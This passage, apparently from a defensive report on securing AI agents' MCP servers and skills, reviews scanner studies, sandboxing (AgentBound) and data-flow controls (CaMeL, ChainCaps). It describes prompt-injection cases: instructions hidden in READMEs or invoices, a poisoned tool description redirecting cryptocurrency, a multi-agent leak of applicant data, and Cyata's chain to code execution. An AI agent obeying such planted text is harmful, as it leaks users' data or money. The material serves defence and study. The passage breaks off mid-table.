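Several research groups have tested scanners on servers and skills already known to be vulnerable or malicious. *VIPER-MCP* used 130 MCP servers with known flaws and 130 without. Its scanner missed 10 of the flawed servers (7.7%) and raised no false alarms. Two existing tools, MCPSafetyScanner and Cisco's MCP Scanner, each missed about 64% or more. The comparison favours the new scanner because the researchers chose the type of flaw it looks for, in which outside data reaches a dangerous operation. It missed servers with kinds of flaw it does not yet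 model, including SQL injection. SQL injection was the most common flaw in Trend Micro's study, so the scanner would probably miss more than 7.7% of the flaws in an ordinary collection of servers.

For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated and tested 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and found that two open-source scanners had limited effectiveness. One of them, mcp-scan, must launch a server to scan it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan ends. A firm that scans its converter this way should use a machine with no invoices or passwords on it.

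Skill scanners have had more testing, and two of the tests include Cisco's Skill Scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged skills from 13 public collections and tested three scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills, all from collections it had not used to train its own detectors.

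| Test set | Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 malicious, 60 harmless | Cisco Skill Scanner | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| 80 malicious, 60 harmless | OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 67.5% | 28.3% |
| 839 malicious, 545 harmless | Cisco Skill Scanner | 97.5% | 1.1% |
| 839 malicious, 545 harmless | SkillFortify | 74.7% | 49.9% |
| 839 malicious, 545 harmless | SkillSpector | 100% | 0.6% |

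Cisco's scanner missed fewer than one in ten malicious skills in the smaller test and nearly all of them in the larger one, but the tests used different samples and settings. In the larger test, Wang and colleagues counted only alerts that the scanner rated high or critical, gave all three scanners only the main instruction text, without scripts, and ran SkillSpector with its language model switched off. These conditions make the scanners look worse than they would on a complete skill. The smaller test used a more sensitive cut-off, which flagged more than half of the harmless skills. Adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner did not help, as it then missed 15% of the malicious skills and flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

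If 4% of skills were malicious, a skill that passed at the sensitive setting would have a 0.8% chance of being malicious. At the strict setting the chance would be 3.9%, so a pass would give the firm almost no information. SkillFortify flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones, so a pass would raise the chance from 4% to 5.8%. A "scanned by Cisco" badge could refer to either of the first two results, so the firm needs to know the settings as well as the product's name.

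A detector can also perform well on familiar material but badly on new material. The best detector that Wang and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the test skills came from the same collections as the training data. On the new collections, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently because it treated an unfamiliar writing style as suspicious.

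### How far scanners agree

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is the public marketplace for its skills. ClawHub shows the results of three scanners for nearly every skill: VirusTotal, which passes files to about 70 antivirus engines; a static analyser, which looks for patterns in code and text; and a scanner based on a language model. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found 61,990 skills with results from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446, so the scanners disagreed on 23,702, or 38%.

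Other comparisons have found the same pattern. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh, the marketplace in the Paperclip case, and all five flagged only 33 of them. A single scanner's flag rate can also vary between studies. *Context Matters* put VirusTotal's rate on ClawHub at 36%, while the labels in Xiong and Zhang's June data imply a rate of about 8%. ClawHub grew quickly between the two measurements, and the studies may have counted flags differently.

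Part of the explanation is that scanners inspect different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners' results with ClawHub's final verdicts. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150, whereas SkillSpector, which reads a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub judged suspicious but not malicious. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. Several of the researchers also work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, or for the OpenClaw Foundation.

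A scanner may also flag a skill for what it could do, with no sign that it does anything wrong. In Xiong and Zhang's data, 22,862 of the labels behind the language-model scanner's flags were "suspicious" and one was "malicious". About 85% of the skills whose text they could analyse showed signs of at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or using the network, and a useful email skill would show signs of several.

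Scanners for MCP servers also disagree. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) quotes a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, a signal the study itself called unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He attributes the gap to different views of what claims a scan can support. A scanner that flags nearly every server will miss few risky ones, but it can't help the firm choose between two converters.

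To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced annotators judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then weighted the answers to represent a pool of 276. The annotators judged whether each skill showed a definite concern that deserved human review, which is broader than whether it was malicious. The language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills with such a concern, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, 24% deserved review.

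That last figure is far above the 1.8% in the worked example, mainly because concerns were so common in the pool. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved review, and that the firm would gain little by running all three scanners and rejecting anything that any of them flagged. The language-model scanner alone caught about 65 of the 107, with about 32 false alarms. All three together caught about 70, with about 52 false alarms. Two scanners that each catch 60% would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but the misses here clearly overlapped.

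These estimates apply only to the pool. The researchers kept only skills whose latest version in June matched a copy archived in March, to be sure they were judging the same files the scanners had seen. The audit therefore excludes skills that change often, where a new danger is more likely to appear.

### The marketplace test

OX Security tested 11 marketplaces by submitting its own server to each. The server was a proof of concept with no real malware in it, according to Xakep, a Russian computer-security magazine. OX Security reports in *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* that nine marketplaces accepted the server without review and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves one marketplace unaccounted for. According to Xakep, some of the marketplaces that accepted the server had hundreds of thousands of visitors a month.

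The nine acceptances are good evidence that those marketplaces did not require a careful review before listing a server. They don't show how many real attacks those marketplaces would have let through. A marketplace that scanned the server for working malware could have correctly passed it, because it contained none.

The block at GitHub is encouraging, but it came from a single attempt, so by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%. OX doesn't explain the block in its summary. GitHub may have found something wrong with the code, or it may restrict who can publish, and these would be different kinds of evidence about the servers it lists.

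OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* recommends installing servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. It is sensible to choose a marketplace with some barrier over one with none. A later article by OX's research team lead, *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), is more critical and claims that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of Bouncer, the scanner Google introduced for Android apps in 2012. That claim is overstated if GitHub's registry blocked OX's own server. Bouncer was also not a high standard, since researchers got malware past it.

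The dead server addresses that OX found in public registries are indirect evidence that at least some marketplaces were not regularly re-checking their listings, since a simple automatic lookup would have found these entries. Infosecurity Magazine lists GitHub's registry and the official MCP registry among the sources, but OX does not say which registry held which dead entries.

### What ClawHub's checks led to

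Early in 2026, researchers at Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Koc and colleagues report that Koi later raised the number to 824 as the marketplace grew. The malicious skills included programs that stole passwords, hidden commands that gave an attacker control of the machine, and instructions that talked users into installing malware.

By the end of May, ClawHub had a verification process. After the three scanners had run, a language model classified the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on their results and information about the skill's origin. For 99.6% of skills, the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ClawHub then issued a "skill card" that documented the skill. ClawHub did not yet sign skills, though this had been proposed as a further step.

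This is much more than the nine marketplaces in OX's test seem to have done, but ClawHub still listed skills that had not passed. The 67,453 public skills in the May snapshot included the 25,504 with a suspicious verdict and the 206 with a malicious one. A deployer therefore has to look up the verdict for the exact version it wants. Comparing the 206 with Koi's 824 doesn't show that the marketplace became safer, because the snapshot leaves out any skills that ClawHub had already removed.

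Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment from users, and the number of skills had almost doubled in three months.

### What "scanned" and "listed" support

Before relying on any directory, including one run by a large company such as GitHub, Anthropic or OpenAI, the invoice firm should read the directory's policy to find out which checks it carries out and on which version, whether it repeats them after an update, and what it disclaims. A check on the first version alone would have passed `postmark-mcp`, and a review of source code can't show what a remote server runs. The policy describes only what the directory intends to do, so the firm still needs evidence of how well the checks work.

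Scan results also go out of date. *Exposed by Design* found a three-day churn rate of 41.6% among MCP servers on the open internet, and warns that individual findings may describe servers that no longer exist. A firm that cites a scan should give the scan's date and rerun the scan whenever the server changes.

The firm can measure recall for the failure it cares about most. A programmer could make 20 altered copies of the converter that each upload the invoice in a different way, and run the scanner on them in an isolated machine. If the scanner flags all 20, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the scanner catches at least 86% of uploads of the kinds the programmer thought of. If it flags only 12, a clean scan is weak evidence that a converter doesn't upload invoices. The firm should also scan the unaltered converter and a few programs it trusts, because a scanner that flags everything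 would also flag all 20 altered copies.

Without such a test, "scanned" supports the claim that a named scanner, with a stated version and settings, examined these exact files on this date and raised no alert. "Listed" supports the claim that a marketplace offered a server under this name on this date and, if its records show a review, that the server passed the review's checks. For the converter, a clean scan makes it somewhat more likely that invoices stay on the firm's machine. How much more likely depends on the scanner's recall. The scan is almost no evidence that the returned text is correct.

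## Anthropic's Git and Filesystem servers used together

Reviews, version pins and scans usually cover one server at a time, but most agents use several. In January 2026 Cyata, which sells security software for AI agents, published a case in which two servers were more dangerous together than either was alone.

Anthropic's Git server lets an agent work with Git, a program that developers use to record changes to their code. The Filesystem server lets an agent read and write files. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Git server was a reference implementation, meant to show other developers how to safely give agents access to repositories, the folders that Git tracks.

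### Three flaws and a chain

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in the Git server:

| Flaw | What an agent could do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| The server created repositories in any folder | Turn a private folder into a repository, then read or remove its files | 2025.9.25 |
| The server did not enforce the deployer's choice of repository | Work on other repositories on the same machine | 2025.12.18 |
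| The server passed arguments to Git unchecked | Overwrite files | 2025.12.17 |

An attacker needed only to plant instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a project's README file, which is known as prompt injection. The attacker did not need access to the machine.

With the Git server alone, an attacker could delete files or load private ones into the model's context. To run their own program, they also needed a tool that writes files. Some repository settings make Git run commands during routine operations. Cyata used the Git server to create a repository, used the Filesystem server to write its settings, and then called an ordinary Git tool, which ran the commands. A code editor's built-in file writing would also have worked. Cyata believes that most setups had either the Filesystem server or such an editor, but gives no count, and adds that some of these routes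 are now more restricted.

Cyata sent its first report to Anthropic on 24 June 2025. The next day its status changed to "informative", which meant Anthropic had not accepted it as a vulnerability. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report, which included the chain. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. Seeing what the two servers could do together may have persuaded Anthropic, but the second report also contained a new flaw, so the dates don't show which made the difference.

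On 17 December Anthropic committed a fix, and all three flaws received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Version 2025.9.25 had already closed one of them by removing the tool for creating repositories, according to *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Cyata's chain begins with that tool, so the September version probably blocked the chain. But a deployer who had pinned the server in August would have had no vulnerability record to prompt an update until December. GitLab's advisory database gives 2025.12.18 as the first version that enforces the deployer's choice of repository, so getting all three fixes requires at least that version.

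Nobody has reported an attack that used these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) listed exploitation as "none" on 19 December, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence of attacks after Cyata published its findings.

### What came from the bugs and what came from the pair

The Git server was unsafe on its own because of ordinary programming mistakes in which the code accepted a path or an argument without checking it. A Cyata researcher found the first of these by reading the code, and a reviewer could have done the same without knowing about the Filesystem server. Anthropic also broke the attack chain by changing only the Git server. TechRadar quotes Cyata's view that each server might look safe in isolation but that the two made a "toxic combination", which understates the Git server's own flaws.

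Together, the two servers let an attacker run commands. This needed no flaw in the Filesystem server, which wrote files in a folder where it had permission to write. Cyata's first attempt to run code failed because it relied on a script that needs execute permission, which the Filesystem server doesn't grant to the files it writes. A reviewer could reasonably have taken this as evidence that nothing the agent wrote would run as a program. That conclusion was sound for the Filesystem server alone but false once the Git server was installed, because Git can run commands from its settings without that permission.

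Severity scores also miss the risk of combining the servers, because each score describes a flaw in one product and can't take account of what else a particular deployer has installed. The repository-creation flaw scored 6.5 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives 6.3 for the unchecked arguments. Both count as "medium", so a firm that rushes to fix only "high" and "critical" flaws would have left these for later, even if it ran both servers.

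Updating the Git server removes the bugs but doesn't prove that the pair is safe. If the Filesystem server can write to a folder that contains a genuine repository, the deployer still has to find out whether an agent could change that repository's settings. Cyata advises users to update and to audit which servers run together.

### Kelly's condition for joining modules

Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem when they began to run several applications on shared computers and wanted to replace one application at a time. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, worked out how to divide the safety argument into modules, one for each application.

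Two modules are worth joining if one supports a claim that the other needs. Kelly adds that the evidence and assumed context of each must be consistent with the other's. If one module's argument holds at 10–20°C and another's at 20–30°C, both may be correct, but engineers can't rely on them together. Kelly warns that this consistency is hard to achieve because assumptions may be buried inside an analysis or a model. He therefore requires each module to list all its context at its interface, including assumptions made deep inside the argument.

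Suppose someone had written modules for Anthropic's two servers. In the Git module, they would probably have assumed that a repository's settings come from a trusted developer. In the Filesystem module, they would have assumed that whatever an agent writes in the permitted folders is only data. These assumptions conflict when a permitted folder contains a repository. A reviewer could have spotted the conflict without running either server, but only if both assumptions had been written down.

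Even when the modules' contexts are consistent, Kelly does not expect joining them to produce a complete argument, because interactions need their own module. Some interactions are intentional, as when one application sends a value to another, and some are accidental, as when one overwrites another's memory. He also includes a case from a European railway standard, in which an accidental effect travels along an intentional connection, such as when a failed unit floods a shared data line.

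An agent's context connects its servers in this way, because text from one server can influence calls to another. On an aircraft, engineers can rule out much accidental interference between applications by showing once, for all of them, that the computer keeps their memory separate. A host that puts all its servers' text into one context has no such separation.

### Why component contracts are hard to reuse

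*The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, by Graydon and Bate, examines reusable safety guarantees for vehicle software and finds several obstacles. Applied to tool servers, the idea is that a publisher would state what its server guarantees and list the assumptions, an assessor would check the evidence, and every deployer could reuse the result.

A component has no hazards of its own. For example, a program that estimates the fuel level in a truck has neither mass nor energy, but a wrong estimate could mislead the driver into running out of fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine stops. The people who write a reusable component don't know which system it will go into, so its contract is a guess about what that system will require. Graydon and Bate's *On the Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* recommends not singling out any contract for a reusable component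 as a "safety" contract.

The list of assumptions is also likely to be incomplete. Programmers can't reliably name everything their software depends on, and a formal model may oversimplify the world. The Filesystem server's publisher could have guaranteed that the server writes only in permitted folders and supported this with excellent tests. Probably no one would have thought to add "assuming that no other program takes commands from these files". Ye and Kelly's contract starts from the application's needs, which helps, but the application's developers would still have had to think of this failure.

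Graydon and Bate accept reuse but propose separating the evidence that holds everywhere from the evidence that each developer must produce again. An assessor can check once that a test plan covers the requirements, but the developers have to rerun the tests whenever they compile the program for a different processor. For a tool server, deployers could share a review of one version's code, but each would have to test whether hostile text can misdirect its own agent, because the result depends on the model, the host and the other servers. Graydon and Bate would also have developers look for violations of unwritten assumptions before relying on a reused component.

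### The lethal trifecta in the invoice agent

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives deployers one dangerous combination to look for. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
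- a way to send data out.

He argues that MCP makes it easy to assemble this combination by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also have all three. GitHub's official server could read public comments that anyone can write, open private repositories, and publish what it found there.

The invoice firm's servers each have only one or two. The table assumes that the publishers are honest, that the firm has blocked the converter's network access, and that the firm uses the email package only to send messages.

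| Server | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| File converter | Other suppliers' invoices, if the agent handles several in one session | Text from any invoice | No |
| Accounting service | The ledger | No | No |
| Email package | No | No | Yes |

The agent has all three, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead it to email the ledger to an attacker even if every server behaved as specified.

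Testing the servers in pairs would not reveal this. Without the email package the ledger has no way out, without the accounting service there is no ledger to steal, and without the converter the attacker's text never arrives. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with rules that take effect only when several capabilities are present at once. In his notation the trifecta would be

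({private data, untrusted content, way out}, {leak})

The leak is possible only with all three capabilities, not with any two. Spera proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. He acknowledges that the mathematics is old and claims novelty only for applying it to AI agents, and he has a provisional patent on his method. He found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities together. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often they are harmful.

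Two servers can be enough for an attack if the publisher of one is dishonest, because that server's tool descriptions and results are untrusted content. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated this with a malicious weather server that used the agent to obtain financial data from a separate banking server.

Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since that is a failing grade in web security. The invoice agent can't do its job without invoices, a ledger and email, so the firm would have to restrict outgoing email, for instance with a gateway that allows only the recipients who belong to each invoice. The trifecta concerns stolen data, however, and an attacker doesn't need a way to send anything out to change an account number or carry out Cyata's chain.

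### Counting the combinations

With n servers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Larger groups grow much faster:

| Servers | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,793 |

The invoice firm could test all four of its groups in an afternoon. At one hour per pair, a company with 30 servers would need about 11 working weeks to test every pair, and it would still miss any problem that requires three servers. A new version of one server would then put 29 of the results in doubt. If every server changed once a month, the company would have to repeat 870 pair tests each month.

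Kelly likewise thought that justifying every configuration of an aircraft's computers would be infeasibly expensive, except in very small systems. He suggested using a module to argue, ideally once, that a set of rules for combining applications is safe. Engineers would then only have to show that each new configuration obeys the rules.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between the agent and its MCP servers to limit where each piece of data may go. The same limits apply to anything derived from that data. If the firm forbids sending ledger data by email, a summary of the ledger can't be emailed either, whichever tools produced it. The deployer describes each tool once, in a file called a manifest, so 30 servers need 30 sets of manifests, and the deployer doesn't have to list the 435 possible pairs of servers.

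Checking at a central point also avoids a weakness of separate monitors. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that the safety of each agent doesn't guarantee the safety of the group, and notes that a monitor attached to one agent may see only a harmless piece of a dangerous program. A host can see more because every tool call passes through it.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks, three times each. Without the rules, between 25% and 68% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules, between 0% and 4.8% succeeded, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the legitimate tasks. On a harder set of legitimate tasks, the program wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% if it started afresh for each task.

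The results depended heavily on the manifests. In a separate comparison, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, while naive ones blocked only 27.3%. The rules also depend on the servers being honest, because a server could send data over its own connection and bypass the program. The rules reduce the work of checking combinations, but the deployer still needs evidence about each server or a way to contain it. For Anthropic's pair, the person who wrote the Git server's manifest would have had to know that a routine Git operation can run commands from a settings file.

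## AgentBound and CaMeL: safety without trusting the tool

A deployer can avoid some of the work of judging a server by assuming it is hostile and limiting the harm it can do. AgentBound limits the files and network addresses that a server's program can reach. CaMeL limits how far a tool's results can influence the agent and which data the agent may pass to each tool. The two systems cover different failures, and neither would have stopped `postmark-mcp`.

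### AgentBound's permission manifest

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind Android permissions to MCP servers. An Android app must declare that it uses the camera or the network before the phone allows it access. Similarly, a local server under AgentBound starts with no access to the user's files or network, and can receive only the kinds of access listed in its manifest.

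The manifest is a short file with an English description of the server and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary covers files, the operating system (including running commands and reading environment variables, where many programs keep passwords), the network, devices such as the microphone, and a few others such as the clipboard. The manifest for the invoice firm's converter would need only two entries, one for reading files and one for writing them.

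These entries are general, so the user has to make them specific when the agent runs. For the converter, the firm would approve read access to the folder of scanned invoices and write access to a folder for the text. For a server with network access, the firm would approve particular addresses. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound aborts the run.

Bühler and colleagues want publishers to write the manifests and distribute them with their servers. Even if a publisher is hostile, a false manifest does less damage than a false tool annotation. If the converter's publisher leaves out network access and the code tries to use it, the sandbox blocks the connection. A dishonest publisher would gain more by requesting too many permissions and hoping that nobody objects. The firm should therefore treat the manifest as a request and ask why a file converter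 would need network access.

The researchers built a manifest generator for servers that don't have a manifest. A language model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, and a stronger model merges them into one for the publisher to review. Like the scanners that use language models, the generator reads text that the publisher controls.

### How accurate the generated manifests are

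AgentBound generated manifests for 296 of the 300 MCP servers with the most stars on GitHub, and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers to ask whether they were correct and complete. About 71 developers never replied. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9% is 17 out of 21, which is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 92%. Developers who replied may also maintain tidier projects than those who didn't.

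As a second check, the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%). Many of those decisions were easy; for example, hardly any server needs a microphone. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely.

Of the 29 differences, the generator had left out 23 capabilities and added 6. Omissions are safer than additions because a server that lacks a needed permission stops working and someone notices. The paper also reports that the generator found 96% of the needed capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with 23 omissions, because the average server would then need about 12 of the 17 capabilities, and only four appear to be common in the larger sample.

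Of the 296 servers, 83% needed network access, 80% needed to read environment variables, 74% to read files and 49% to write them. A server that can read files and use the network can send those files elsewhere. For most servers, safety therefore depends more on which folders and addresses the user approves than on the manifest.

### How the sandbox enforces it

AgentBound runs each server, unmodified, inside a Docker container, which is an isolated environment with its own view of files and network. The container holds only the folders and environment variables that the user has approved. A script in the container then does the following:

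1. It installs the server's package from npm or PyPI.
2. It looks up the numerical network address of each approved website.
3. It adds these addresses to the container's firewall and blocks all other traffic.

The network is still open during the first step, and some packages run their own scripts while they install. A deployer should therefore keep invoices and passwords out of the container until the firewall is in place. The firewall also can't distinguish between websites that share an IP address, as many small sites do.

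AgentBound provides detailed control over access to files, environment variables and the network, but access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing. Its sandbox added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each file or network operation. These delays are too small to justify rejecting it.

### What AgentBound stopped

In the first test, the researchers wrote a server that steals SSH private keys, the secret files people use to log in to other computers. Without the sandbox, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the key file blocked as well, the server couldn't read the key.

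In a test of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five, and stopped part of the last one's attack, which combined several methods. One of the eight was a map server that secretly replaced Google's address with another. The user had approved only Google's address, so the firewall blocked the connection.

The failures all stayed within the approved permissions or never touched the machine's resources. In one case, a server that tells the time had a poisoned description, with an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a "privacy proxy". The agent would make the transfer through a separate, legitimate wallet server, which was permitted to make transfers. A container around the invoice firm's converter would not protect against a poisoned description either.

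This test measures enforcement. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves, and a tester who knew the purpose of the experiment approved the permissions, so the test doesn't show how often a busy employee would approve a request for access to the whole disk.

### CaMeL's planner

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published by Google DeepMind in 2025, addresses the problem of agents being misled. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), it builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the agent's work between two models. The privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and writes a complete plan as a small program. The quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't call any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

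For the invoice firm, the plan might look like this:

```
text    = convert(scan)
invoice = extract(text, "supplier, account, amount, date")
payment = prepare_payment(invoice)
send_email(address_on_file(invoice.supplier), confirmation(payment))
```

The planner writes all four lines before any model reads the invoice. In the second line, the quarantined model picks out the supplier, account number, amount and date. If the invoice contains the sentence "email the ledger to this address", that sentence can at most make the quarantined model return a strange value for one of those fields, because the model can't add a fifth line to the plan.

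An attacker can still do harm with a false value, so CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. As in ChainCaps, the restrictions carry over to anything derived from the value.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. The firm's policy for email could require that every recipient has permission to read everything in the message. Its policy for payments is harder to write, because blocking every account number that came from an invoice would block nearly every payment. A workable version would compare the number with the firm's supplier file and send any mismatch to a person.

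CaMeL trusts some of what a server supplies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts tool descriptions, along with the user's instruction, among the trusted information that may shape the plan. The planner has to know what the tools do, so a poisoned description reaches the one model that is supposed to see no hostile text. A firm that uses CaMeL with third-party servers should write the descriptions itself.

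### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that can be run with or without hidden attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) uses it to compare CaMeL with two other defences. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, so at 95% confidence its true failure rate on attacks like these is below about 0.5%.

But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, the paper's proposed system, completed 59. With attacks present, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356. The researchers ran CaMeL through an adapter and were promoting a rival system, so the comparison may understate CaMeL's performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) repeats an earlier, much higher completion rate of 67%. Deployers can't assume that either rate will hold for their own tasks.

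*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to a harder kind of work, in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In a direct comparison with undefended agents, the adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for each situation that might arise, and about half of each plan never ran.

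CaMeL's policies account for much of its protection and much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with its policies on and off. Without the policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. CaMeL blocked every attack when the policies were on, but it completed far fewer tasks.

Two attacks in the rerun also got past the planner. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner responded with a loop that could call any tool named in the file, so the file's contents again determined the agent's tool calls.

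The same paper discusses payments directed by a document, which CaMeL's designers exclude from the attacks they try to stop. CaMeL is one of four systems that leave roughly the same cases unsolved, and the paper interprets this as a general limit of tracking data. This limit is a problem for the invoice firm because its agent's job is to act on documents that ask for money. A label can show that an account number came from an invoice, but not whether the invoice is genuine.

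### Two successors from 2026

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a plan may run for some time before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their program translates the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, and a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, tests it against rules such as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

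AG means "at every point on every path", so whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. If a path breaks this rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the planner tries again.

This rule would reject every plan for paying an invoice, because the amount has to come from the invoice. A rule about order would be more useful to the firm, such as one that forbids sending a confirmation email before the manager approves the payment. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this, since each applies to only one call. The check treats loops cautiously and may block some safe plans. It also covers only the plan, so a server that departs from the plan when called will still pass.

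The other successor deals with agents that call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into a message to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. It sent the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent's own guarantee still held.

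Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is too small to mean much, so the job-applicant case is the better argument for the new version. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

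### How postmark-mcp's copies left

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the full code of version 1.0.18, the last release of the package that copied its users' email. The tool for sending email accepts a recipient, a subject, a body and a few optional fields, none of which is for BCC recipients. When the tool is called, the code builds a message, adds the developer's address as a BCC recipient, and sends the message to Postmark's own service with the user's access token.

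The copies therefore left through the service the package was supposed to use. Postmark received a valid request from a paying customer and delivered the message to everyone listed. Postmark states that its own systems were unaffected, which fits this account. The user's machine never had to contact the developer's domain, so Snyk's advice to block outgoing connections to that domain was a reasonable precaution but wouldn't have stopped the copies.

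In an early report, Koi wrote that the package copied every email, but in the code for version 1.0.18, a second tool, which sends messages from a template, has no BCC line. A firm that tested a new release by sending only a template message would have found nothing wrong.

Under AgentBound, the package would have needed three environment variables and network access to Postmark. The malicious line did not change those needs, so the manifest would have stayed the same. The sandbox would have kept the package away from the firm's files and other websites, but it would have let the copies through.

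CaMeL would not have prevented this either. Its policy would have checked the recipient in the call, found the correct supplier, and allowed the call, because the package added the second recipient afterwards.

### A recipient check outside the server

A check would have worked if it had examined the message after the package had finished with it. The invoice firm could build one from a proxy, a small program that sits between the package and Postmark:

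1. The firm gives Postmark's access token to the proxy and a worthless substitute to the package.
2. The container's firewall lets the package connect only to the proxy.
3. The proxy reads each outgoing request and compares every recipient, including hidden ones, with those the firm has approved for that invoice.
4. If they match, the proxy inserts the real token and forwards the request.

The firm needs both the firewall and the proxy, because the firewall stops the package from going around the proxy but can't inspect what is inside a permitted connection. The package normally encrypts its requests to Postmark, so the firm would have to direct them to the proxy or set up the proxy to decrypt them.

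The package can also download attachments from any web address the agent gives it. The firewall would block those downloads, and the firm would be tempted to reopen the network. The firm should instead have the proxy fetch the attachments from approved addresses.

With only a recipient check, the package could still put one supplier's bank details in a message to another approved recipient. The proxy could also compare the subject and body with the original tool call. The package would then add very little, and a firm with a programmer might prefer to write its own email tool.

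### What containment leaves open

Applied to the invoice firm, the controls cover these failures:

| Failure | AgentBound | CaMeL | Recipient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local server sends a private file to its publisher's website | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
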